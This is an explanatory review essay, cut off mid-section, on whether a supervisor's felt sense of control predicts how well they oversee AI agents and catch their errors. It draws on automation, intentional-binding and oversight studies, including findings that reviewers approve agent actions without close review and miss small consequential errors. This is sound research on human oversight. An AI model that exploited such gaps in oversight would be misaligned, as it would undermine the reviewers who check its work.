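# Does feeling in control predict how well people oversee AI and catch its errors?

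## What the question is and where it came from

Felt agency, which psychologists usually call the sense of agency, is a person's experience of controlling their own actions and, through them, events in the world. Most people hardly notice it while things go as they intend, and it tends to weaken when a machine takes over part of the work. This matters for people who supervise machines, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a programmer checking what an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little direction) has written. How much in control they feel depends partly on how the work is arranged. It is still unknown whether the feeling predicts anything, and in particular whether a supervisor who feels in control is more likely to notice and correct the machine's errors. Few experiments have tested this directly.

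### The aircraft experiment

Research on how much in control people feel when they work with automation largely starts with a flight simulator study. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, to supervise a simulated aircraft on a fixed flight path. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. One screen showed the path and the surrounding traffic, and a touch screen beside it showed an autopilot panel.

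In each trial another aircraft appeared on the path, and the simulator drew a red circle around it. To avoid a collision, either the person or the machine had to choose a new heading, set it on the panel and engage it. A green light and a short sound marked the engagement. After a delay, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. The participant then estimated the time between the press of the engagement button and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The true delay was always 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, although the experimenters had told participants it could be anywhere from 1 to 2,999.

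Between blocks of trials, the experimenters changed how much of this work the machine did:

| Level of automation | Detecting the conflict | Choosing the heading | Setting it | Engaging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
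| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Each participant completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each block, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the avoidance manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

That last answer is an agency rating, an explicit reply to a question about how far one caused or controlled an outcome. The time estimates are a less direct measure. When people act voluntarily and their action has a clear effect, they tend to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and many of them take a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. The measure is attractive because researchers don't have to ask about control. Explicit questions are more intuitive, as Moore (2016) points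 out in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, but participants may shape their answers to what they think the experimenter expects. Researchers disagree about what binding measures. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a later review, describes the longer intervals in the aircraft task as a weaker perception of the causal link between an action and its effect, which is not quite the same as a weaker feeling of being in charge.

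Both measures of felt agency fell with each step up in automation. Perceived intervals grew longer (F(3,36) = 26.2) and ratings dropped (F(3,36) = 46.2). F compares the variation between the four automation levels with the variation they leave unexplained, so a value near 1 would have meant that automation made no difference. Automation had a strong effect on perceived intervals at the two longer delays and none at 750 milliseconds.

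At three of the four levels of automation, participants finished with the same keypress and judged the same interval. The interval still seemed longer when the machine had chosen the heading, and longer again when it had also set the heading. Berberian and colleagues concluded that selecting and planning an action contribute to felt agency, along with the final act and its result. The fourth level, full automation, is harder to interpret. Participants had nothing to press, so they judged the time from the green light and sound to the message. This changed the event they were timing as well as their role. The drop in the ratings does not have this problem.

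### What the experiment could not measure

The machine detected the conflict at every level, including the one that the researchers called full operator control, and marked it with a red circle, so participants did not have to notice the danger themselves. As far as the description goes, they did not have to catch bad advice either, since the automatic system indicated headings that would avoid the conflict. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that automation lowers felt agency, but no evidence on whether people who feel less agency miss more errors. The two measures of felt agency did move together within each person (the average correlation across the four levels was −0.84, negative because a longer interval means weaker binding), but this does not show that the feeling predicts anything else.

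Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether systems that produce a stronger feeling of control also produce better performance. They remarked that airline passengers believe and hope that the pilot feels in personal control of the aircraft, and their method made it possible to check whether the pilot does. Two members of the team later worked with Le Goff, Rey and colleagues on *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, which tested whether announcing a system's next move raises acceptance, control and performance together.

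Even "performance" covers more than overseeing AI and catching its errors. A person can steer well or finish a task quickly without being good at noticing the automation's mistakes.

### The older worry about supervisors

The concern that automation makes people bad at supervising it is about thirty years older than the simulator experiment. Most researchers still cite the version in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

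Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with what the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may take over as a beginner, at a moment when the process is probably going wrong and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Operators who run a process by hand also know its current state, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to build up that knowledge. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

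Watching an automated system is no easier. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance from 1950 onwards, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw an even more serious problem when a company installs a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person. The person then can't check the computer's decisions as they happen, which she called "an impossible task".

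All this is about what operators can do. Bainbridge said little about how much in control they feel, though one anecdote comes close. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on skill, since a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. His feeling of control rests on real, practised ability, as one would want in a supervisor.

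The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or unable to step in when automation fails. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) mentions the operator's loss of felt agency as one proposed cause. It also mentions accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. However, skill, awareness and felt agency may all decline as the machine does more, even if felt agency has no influence on the other two.

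### The same problem at a programmer's desk

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a billing system. Partway through, the agent stops to ask permission to run a command, and she approves it. After several more approvals, the agent returns a finished change that passes the automated tests, and she has to decide whether to accept it.

The level of automation is how many of the four steps (detecting, deciding, implementing and executing) the machine performs. Here it is high, because the agent found the cause, chose a fix and wrote it, and the programmer authorised the result. Designers can also choose intermediate levels, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

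A programmer's felt agency is her experience of having made the repair happen. Asking her about it afterwards would produce an agency rating, and a timing task might produce evidence of binding, but the two need not agree. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people instructed a computer that then acted for them. They showed no binding for the final outcome, yet they judged that they had caused it when the outcome was meaningful and their instruction specific. The programmer might likewise say confidently that she made the repair happen, even if the timing task showed no binding.

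Actual control is how far a person's decisions and inputs determine what the system does. People can feel in control without having any actual control. Moore gives the example of a pedestrian crossing where a timer runs the lights, and people press the button without noticing that it does nothing. An approval request differs from that button because a refusal normally stops the command. But if the programmer cannot tell what the command will do, her approval determines rather little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account of effective oversight that does not require the overseer to feel in control. On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the ability to know what they need to know about the system), self-control and fitting intentions.

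*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight quality is how well a person uses these mechanisms to notice, correctly identify and correct the system's errors without rejecting correct output. A programmer who rejected every change would let no errors through, but she would be useless as a reviewer because she would also block every correct change. One who senses a problem but changes the wrong line has noticed an error without correcting it. Vigilance contributes to oversight quality by keeping a reviewer attentive through the twentieth approval as well as the second, but an attentive reviewer may still lack the knowledge to see the fault.

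This is now common at work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites developer surveys in which the share using AI agents went from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences.

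Neither team set out to measure how in control people felt, so their results show that oversight needs to improve but not whether asking people about that feeling would help.

### Three rival answers

The hopeful answer is that felt agency is an early sign of good oversight. If choosing and planning strengthen the feeling, as the aircraft experiment suggests, and also keep a supervisor's understanding of the system up to date, then felt agency should fall before the supervisor misses an error. This would be convenient because a rating takes a few seconds to collect, whereas measuring error detection means planting faults in people's work or waiting for real ones. It would also support the proposals to design interfaces so that supervisors feel more in control.

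A more skeptical answer is that felt agency measures comfort. On this view, a high rating means that people like the arrangement and would accept more of it. An employer may well want to know that, but someone responsible for safety could not use the rating to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

Feeling in control might also mislead people, and there is at least suggestive evidence that it does. In two experiments, Ueda and colleagues had a total of 60 adults use a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Without the participants' knowledge, a computer reduced the visible error by a set percentage. Participants felt more in control with some of this hidden help than with none, and the feeling began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error. Their ratings seem to have depended on how good the result looked. Ueda and colleagues found this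 encouraging for design, because a small contribution from the operator may be enough to sustain the feeling of control. But a supervisor could then feel firmly in control while a machine corrected nearly all of their mistakes, which is a concern for oversight. The task included no machine errors for participants to catch, so the study shows that the feeling can be inflated, but not that this leads people to miss errors.

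*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feeling vigilant from being vigilant in work with AI agents. Its participants were often highly confident while overlooking defects that produced no visible failure. But they reported confidence, and a person can be confident that code is right without feeling that they contributed to it.

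## What a rating of felt control records

To choose between these answers, we need to know what a supervisor bases her rating of felt control on. The rating could be useful for oversight if it reflects how far her decisions determined the result. But if she bases it mainly on whether things turned out well, she could give the same rating when a machine quietly did her work for her.

### How the feeling arises

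The most common explanation of felt control is the comparator account. When someone decides to move, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If they match, the person feels that they made the movement, and a mismatch weakens or removes that feeling. In line with this, Sato and Yasuda, in *Illusion of sense of self-agency*, found that felt agency depended largely on how much the actual feedback differed from the prediction.

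The account originally covered bodily movements, and researchers later extended it to events in the outside world. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, question this extension because the evidence that copies of motor commands help people predict outcomes beyond the body is only mixed. When a programmer presses a key to approve an agent's command, her brain can predict how the key will feel, but that prediction doesn't help her judge whether the command will fix the billing bug.

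People can also feel agency without moving. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which participants kept still and watched themselves in a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out his or her own arms. If participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported some control over the helper's hands. They had issued no motor command, so the feeling must have come from something else.

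Two later accounts include such sources. Synofzik and colleagues separate a basic feeling of agency, which comes from movement and perception, from a later judgement that also depends on beliefs and context. In Moore and Fletcher's cue-integration account, people combine several cues and give more weight to the reliable ones. When feedback is quick and detailed, they can rely on comparing the result with their prediction. When it is slow or ambiguous, they rely more on other cues, such as having chosen the action, how easily they chose it and whether they reached the goal.

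These cues differ in how much they reveal about actual control:

| Cue | Connection with actual control |
|---|---|
| The result matches a prediction | Close if the person can predict the result in detail, loose if the prediction is only that things will work out |
| The result follows quickly | Indirect: delay makes steering harder, but the system may still carry out every command |
| The person chose the action | Close if the options lead to different results, none if the system ignores the choice |
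| The choice came easily | None in itself |
| The person reached the goal | None unless their own inputs helped |
| The person knew what was coming | None in itself, as with the helper's hands |

### Better results from fewer commands

Wen and colleagues designed an experiment in which participants succeeded more when they had less actual control. Seventeen students steered a dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as they could. The dot moved at a constant speed, and each tap on the left or right key turned it by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. The experimenters did not mention this assistance and told participants only that the dot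 would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each of the 60 trials, participants rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

In the assisted trials, the computer ignored on average 31.5% of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. Participants still felt more in control with the assistance than without it (F(1,16) = 8.92), and only one noticed that many commands had no effect on the dot. Their ratings rose at the two longer delays, where the assistance also helped them reach the square sooner. At the shortest delay, 100 milliseconds, it changed neither their speed nor their ratings.

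Wen and colleagues take the result at the shortest delay to mean that participants relied on comparing their commands with the dot's movements when feedback was quick. But the computer was discarding almost a third of their commands, and an accurate comparison should have lowered the ratings. Participants seem not to have noticed the missing commands even under the best conditions in the experiment.

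Ratings followed success fairly closely. The average correlation between a participant's rating and the time a trial took was −0.52, so participants tended to feel more in control on quicker trials. In a statistical model of the data, assistance affected ratings only by improving performance, with a standardised indirect effect of 0.13 and a direct effect of 0.00. The model cannot prove that performance caused the feeling, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, because the experiment measured both as outcomes. The model's perfect fit adds little support, because it links every pair of variables except the two that the experimenters varied independently, and so would have fitted almost any data.

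Delay also influenced how much control participants felt. They did at least as well with assistance and a 400-millisecond delay as they did without assistance and a 100-millisecond delay, yet they felt less in control. They apparently noticed the delay but didn't notice that the dot wasn't following their commands.

The computer removed only mistakes. Participants wanted the dot in the square, and some may have reasonably taken the question about control to mean whether the dot did what they wanted. But a supervisor also has to handle a machine that is heading somewhere she does not want it to go, and then it matters a great deal whether her commands have any effect.

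Researchers disagree about how much success affects people's ratings of control. In a 2007 study by Metcalfe and Greene, participants used a mouse to catch some letters and avoid others. Sometimes the experimenters disturbed the cursor's movement, and sometimes the game counted near misses as hits. Wen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that performance strongly influenced ratings, even when lenient scoring had improved it. Charalampaki and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that once the experimenters had interfered, ratings depended more on how the cursor followed the hand than on the number of hits. This study may be compatible with the delayed-dot experiment, since a jittery cursor is easier to notice than a missing turn in a dot that already responds late. If so, ratings would fall when people notice a loss of control and otherwise depend on the result.

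### Telling people about the help, and increasing it

Telling people that the computer is helping may not correct this. Ueda and colleagues report that in a 2017 study by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, felt agency rose with assistance even when participants knew about it, and they credited themselves with the improvement. This makes the finding more relevant to AI-assisted work, where people normally know that a machine is involved. Still, a person can know that a system is helping without knowing which of their own inputs it has overridden.

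In Ueda and colleagues' joystick experiments, the computer secretly helped participants in some trials and enlarged the visible error in others. Participants rated how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed, each from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with those from trials in which the computer did not intervene. The 80–95% automation levels come from the second experiment and the other partial levels from the first. Each experiment had 30 participants and included full automation.

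| What the computer did to the visible error | Felt control | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged it by 66% | Lower | Lower |
| Enlarged it by 33% | No significant difference | Lower |
| Reduced it by 33% | Higher | Higher |
| Reduced it by 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| Reduced it by 80%, 85% or 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| Reduced it by 95% | Lower | Higher |
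| Removed it entirely | Lower | Higher |

In the last two rows, participants thought they had performed very well but felt less in control than when they had no help. This counts against the view that a control rating measures only satisfaction with the result. Ueda and colleagues suggest that participants had a rough idea of where their joystick movements should have put the cursor, and that the difference became too large to overlook when the cursor followed the target almost perfectly despite their clumsy steering.

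Felt control dropped detectably only when automation exceeded 90%, although with 30 people the experiment could have missed a small drop at or below that level. The threshold is specific to this task. Ueda and colleagues expect that people could still feel in control at even higher levels of automation if the results were harder to predict, such as when steering a tanker that responds slowly. The same reasoning would apply to a programmer who has only a vague idea of what an agent's finished code should look like.

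Pleasant outcomes might also raise ratings, which would support the comfort reading more directly, but the evidence conflicts. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cites work in which good outcomes raised explicit ratings more consistently than they affected indirect measures. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) found that voluntary action affected ratings, but whether the outcome was good or bad did not. A review, *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (2021), also warns of hindsight bias in self-reports. A programmer who gives her rating after the tests have passed may remember feeling more in control than she did at the time.

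### Ratings and binding often disagree

Intentional binding might avoid some of these problems, and it could replace a rating if both measured the same feeling. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested whether they do with 78 people in Budapest. In one task, participants pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later. They then held down the space bar for as long as the interval had seemed to last. In comparison trials, the computer played two tones and participants reproduced the interval between them.

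A second task tested another indirect measure, sensory attenuation, which is the tendency to hear a tone as quieter when one has caused it. After each block of key-press trials in either task, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they felt that their key presses had produced the tones.

Participants showed the usual binding effect, but the strength of a person's binding did not correlate significantly with their ratings or with their sensory attenuation. Dewey and Knoblich chose a sample size to detect correlations of 0.3 or more, so they could have missed weaker ones. The rating question may also have been too easy, because every key press produced a tone and participants had little reason to give different answers.

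Other experiments have also separated the two measures. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) found that they dissociated in a task where actions caused outcomes only some of the time. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) showed that removing a short break between two phases of an experiment reversed an effect on ratings but did not change the effect on binding. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn to control outcomes, although better performance generally goes with higher ratings. Judged by binding, a trainee would therefore seem to feel less in control as she learned to control a system.

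This is compatible with the aircraft experiment, where ratings and time estimates moved together closely, because that experiment compared the same people at different levels of automation, while Dewey and Knoblich compared different people. Automation can lower both measures in everybody even if the people with the strongest binding are not the ones who give the highest ratings. Agreement within each person therefore doesn't make binding a good way to tell which of two supervisors feels more in control.

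### Is binding about intention at all?

*No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic challenge. Earlier experiments had often compared a voluntary action with just one alternative, which left other explanations open. Kong and colleagues compared intervals that began with a voluntary movement, a passive movement or an external sensory event, and made all three about equally predictable. Intervals seemed shorter after either kind of movement than after the external event, but the researchers found no binding specific to intention. They concluded that the effect comes from combining sensory information and predicting timing, and that researchers should reconsider using it as a stand-in for felt agency.

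Intention may, however, add something to binding, at least in some set-ups. Suzuki and colleagues had found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment and found systematically more compression in active than in passive trials, according to FORRT's *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

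*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), an experiment on shared tasks, supports part of each position. Binding was largely the same whether people acted alone, with another person or with a computer, which suggests that it mainly reflects how predictable the outcome is. But among pairs of people, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and they tended to lead the joint movement. No comparable relation appeared with a computer partner, which dominated the task. This is a particular problem here because, of the three arrangements, working with a computer most resembles supervising a machine.

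Another difficulty is that an AI agent may work for many minutes before it returns a result, much longer than the delays in studies of binding. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions*, found binding at a delay of 250 milliseconds but not at 550 or 850. Dewey and Knoblich found a stronger effect at longer delays and mention reports of binding at up to 4 seconds, so the limit seems to depend on the method.

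Sometimes the effect does not appear. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), intervals seemed shorter after passive movements than after active ones at two of three delays, the opposite of the usual pattern. The paper concludes that participants had no implicit sense of agency, but this assumes that binding is a valid measure of agency, which is disputed.

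Even so, the basic binding effect is fairly robust. Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum reproduced it online in 190 people, at about its usual size (*Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, 2024). Binding had no clear relation to participants' general beliefs about their agency, although the data could not exclude correlations of about 0.2.

Veillette and colleagues also used a task with a right answer. Participants moved a mouse for four seconds while two dots moved around the screen, then chose the dot they thought they had influenced. The computer adjusted their share of control over the dot they really influenced until they chose correctly 75% of the time. This estimates how much actual control a person needs to detect it reliably. A control rating has no such right answer, so researchers can judge its accuracy only if they know separately how much control the person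 had, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Giving instructions to a computer

In the second experiment by Didion and colleagues, from October 2026, participants pressed a key, the computer spoke the word "left" or "right", and a game character moved in that direction, winning or losing points. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. The analysis covered 47 people recruited online.

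The interval between the key press and the spoken word seemed shorter than expected, by about 42 milliseconds on average. The interval between the word and the character's movement seemed about 31 milliseconds longer than expected, but this difference was not significant. Didion and colleagues concluded that participants had an instinctive feeling of agency over the computer's first response, but none over the outcome they had commanded. Their first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, had produced a similar result in a less meaningful task.

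The conclusion may be a little too strong. Didion and colleagues analysed the errors that remained after allowing for the true length of each interval. These remaining errors average about zero across the data set, so if one interval seems shorter than average, another has to seem longer. The comparison is good evidence that binding was weaker for the outcome than for the spoken word, but less good evidence that there was no binding at all. However, the researchers report that uncorrected errors gave a similar pattern in the first experiment.

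Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character to move. Most gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ratings when the computer had. The ratings reflected actual control better than binding did here, since binding did not differ between the two conditions. When the computer chose, ratings stayed low whether the character won or lost points, so participants were not simply claiming credit for good results.

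Participants in the game could easily see whether their choice had determined the direction, whereas in the dot experiment the computer's contribution was hidden among dozens of small corrections. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict Wen and colleagues. Work with an AI agent can resemble either case. A programmer who tells an agent to rename a particular function can see whether it did so. If she asks it to fix the billing system, she may be unable to separate her contribution from the many choices it made on its own.

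### Why low scores make prediction difficult

If nearly everyone who delegates work reports very little control, their ratings cannot be much help in predicting who will catch an error. Correlation depends on differences between people or occasions, and ratings clustered near the bottom of the scale differ little. The small differences that remain may also be mostly noise.

A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose felt agency and error detection have a correlation of r across a wide range of arrangements, from working by hand to delegating everything. If a study includes only people who delegate, and the spread of their ratings is a fraction u of the full spread, the expected correlation becomes

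r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3, r′ is about 0.17. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study would need roughly 30 people if it were 0.5 and about 270 if it were 0.17. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small study of delegated work could miss the correlation even if felt agency were a useful predictor across the full range.

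People can differ even when the average is low. In Didion and colleagues' second experiment, time estimates varied between people about as much for the commanded outcome as for the spoken word, with standard deviations of 109 and 101 milliseconds. But because there was no binding on average, it is hard to tell whether these differences reflect felt agency or how well people judge fractions of a second.

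Ratings can vary more when people give specific instructions, but a single rating at the end of a task still doesn't show how the feeling of control changed along the way. A programmer may have felt firmly in control for the first few approvals and barely in control by the twentieth. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency in technologies that support thinking and found a lack of objective measures. They point out that ratings taken after an interaction tend to miss quick changes during it.

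One proposed alternative is to record brain activity continuously. Among 27 people playing a card game that involved taking risks, activity in the beta frequency band was higher when players believed an AI was assisting them. But players who believe they have help might also pay attention differently or try less hard, so the signal would need to be tested against changes in actual control before anyone used it to monitor someone supervising an AI.

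## What it would take for felt agency to predict error detection

Suppose a company records how much in control its reviewers feel, plants faults in the work they check, and finds that high ratings and high catch rates go together. It still wouldn't know what to do with the finding, because "felt agency predicts error detection" can mean at least four things. Each would justify a different decision:

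| Claim | Comparison that tests it | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces with higher average felt agency have better detection | Many interfaces, each with its average rating and detection rate | Using ratings to choose an interface |
| People who feel more agency detect more errors | Different people doing the same work | Using ratings to help select staff |
| The same person detects more on tasks where they feel more agency | Each person's tasks with one another | Warning a reviewer, or calling in a colleague, when her rating drops |
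| Raising the feeling causes better detection | Random assignment to conditions that change the feeling and as little else as possible | Making felt agency a design goal |

These claims can be true or false independently, and the relation can even run in opposite directions. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* takes an example from the methodologist Hamaker. Faster typists make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. A manager would therefore get fewer errors by hiring fast typists, but more by telling the existing staff to speed up.

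The same could be true of felt agency. Experienced reviewers might feel more in control than novices and also catch more errors, while every reviewer feels most in control on familiar tasks and checks those less carefully. Ratings would then help to select staff, but a warning triggered by a drop in a reviewer's rating would tend to go off when that reviewer was checking more carefully.

*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) discusses many such reversals. It cites a simulation in which a relation reversed completely in 1.67% of randomly generated tables, so full reversals may be fairly uncommon. But a relation that holds across people can also disappear within each person, which would be enough to make a live warning useless.

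Research on felt agency has already found something like a reversal. According to the review *Sense of Agency and Skills Learning in Virtual-Mediated Environment*, Nataraj and colleagues gave one group positive feedback on a target-reaching task and another group negative feedback. The positive group had higher felt agency and performed better, but during that group's training, felt agency rose while performance fell. This isn't direct evidence about catching errors, but it shows that the relationship between felt agency and performance can depend on whether we compare groups or follow one group through training.

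### What the correlation of −0.84 means

In the aircraft experiment, time estimates and agency ratings had an average correlation of −0.84 within participants. Berberian and colleagues calculated a correlation for each of the 13 participants, using their average time estimate and their agency rating at each of the four automation levels, and then averaged the results. Neither measure counts how many errors a participant caught.

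The correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Any two quantities that change steadily in one direction over four levels will be strongly correlated. If a person's ratings fall in equal steps and their time estimates grow at every step, the correlation cannot be weaker than about −0.77, however unevenly the estimates grow. Each participant also gave only one rating per level, so the data cannot show whether the two measures move together when the level of automation stays the same.

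If the experimenters had included some bad headings and counted how many the participants caught, that number might have fallen with more automation, as the ratings did. The two would then have correlated, but it would still have been unclear whether feeling in control affected how many bad headings participants caught.

### When automation changes both

An example with invented numbers shows why. Reviewers who do a task by hand give an average agency rating of 80 out of 100 and detect 80% of errors. Reviewers who use automation give an average rating of 40 and detect 50%. Within each group, reviewers with higher ratings detect no more errors than those with lower ratings.

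Suppose that the groups are equally large and that both ratings and detection rates vary around their group averages with a standard deviation of 10 points. Pooling the groups gives

r = (20 × 15) / (√(20² + 10²) × √(15² + 10²)) ≈ 0.74

where 20 and 15 are the distances of each group from the overall averages of 60 and 65. A line fitted to the pooled data would suggest that every 10 points of felt agency are worth 6 percentage points of detection. A designer who relied on it might give the automated system a friendlier approval screen that raised the average rating from 40 to 60, and expect detection to improve by 12 points. Detection would stay at 50%, because the screen changed nothing that affects it.

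The ratings in this example predict detection in a weak sense, because they hint at which group a reviewer belongs to. But the company already knows who works with automation. To be useful, a rating has to add to what the company knows about the person, the task and the system. According to *The role of action effects in motor sequence planning and execution*, it is an open question whether a loss of felt agency itself harms performance, even for simple movements.

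Medical researchers face much the same problem when they want a quick measurement to stand in for a slow one, such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. The quick measurement was pathological complete response, which means roughly that drug treatment before surgery left no detectable invasive cancer. It was a good guide to a patient's prospects, since patients who had a complete response went on to have events such as relapse at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But how much a treatment improved the response rate barely predicted how much it reduced those later events (R² = 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so the response rate was a poor guide to which treatment to choose.

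Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why this can happen, which also apply to felt agency. A treatment can affect survival by another route, just as extra approval requests might raise felt agency while using up a reviewer's attention. Some patients have better prospects on both measures from the start, as skilled reviewers might. Doctors also treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which can hide the connection between response and survival. A company that sent work with low agency ratings to a second reviewer could hide the connection between agency and detection in the same way. Fewer errors would reach customers, and the ratings might seem useless because the company had acted on them. Researchers should therefore measure detection before the second review.

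A stand-in measure sometimes predicts the outcome of interest well. In eight trials of treatment for another group of breast cancer patients, effects on disease-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. But such a relation may not last. In advanced colorectal cancer, the R² for progression-free survival was 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest that new follow-up treatments may have weakened the relation. A link between felt agency and error detection could likewise weaken as AI tools change.

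To show that ratings of felt agency can help choose interfaces, researchers would need a set of experiments that each compare interfaces on both felt agency and error detection. One experiment with two interfaces provides only one such comparison, even if a thousand participants make it precise.

### When to ask for the rating

A rating also has to come early enough to be a prediction. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), 22 volunteers steered a dot to a target that switched between white and blue at random intervals. They succeeded if the dot arrived while the target was white and failed if it arrived while the target was blue. They couldn't steer precisely enough to choose the moment, so the result was close to chance, with about 50 successes and 48 failures per person. Successful and failed trials did not differ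 significantly in time taken or number of key presses.

The word "Success" or "Fail" then appeared, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they had been in control of the dot. They gave higher ratings after successes (F(1,21) = 45.7), although they had steered about equally well in both cases. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* reports the same pattern for most studies that use ratings. If reviewers rate their control after learning whether they missed a fault, their ratings may therefore correlate with detection even if their feeling of control while working did not predict it.

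El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, used a design that would help test whether felt agency predicts error detection. Their 40 participants chose between gambles, alone or with others, and rated how responsible they felt, which is related to felt control but not identical to it. They gave the rating before seeing the outcome in a third of the trials, after seeing it in another third, and not at all in the rest. In a study of oversight, the early ratings would show whether the feeling predicts how well people catch errors, and comparing them with the late ratings would show how much knowing the outcome changes the rating. The unrated trials would show whether being asked for a rating changes how people review.

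Psychologists think the feeling of agency people have before a result arrives helps them anticipate whether an action will succeed. But this feeling can rise simply because the choice came easily, which is a weakness of ratings taken before the result. Still, *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* found that the actual relation between actions and their immediate results was the most important cue, so an early rating may contain some information about control.

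A programmer's rating of how in control she feels could serve as a live warning only if she gave it before inspecting the agent's work. Finding a fault is also a result, and it might make her feel more in control because she found it, or less because the agent made a mistake.

### Catching more errors by objecting more often

A reviewer can catch more faults either because she recognises them better or because she objects to more outputs, including correct ones. Even a well-timed rating of felt agency could therefore predict only her readiness to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate this readiness from the ability to recognise faults.

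The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the impressions overlap, and she objects whenever the impression is strong enough. Her hit rate is the share of faulty outputs she objects to, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she objects to. From these come two quantities:

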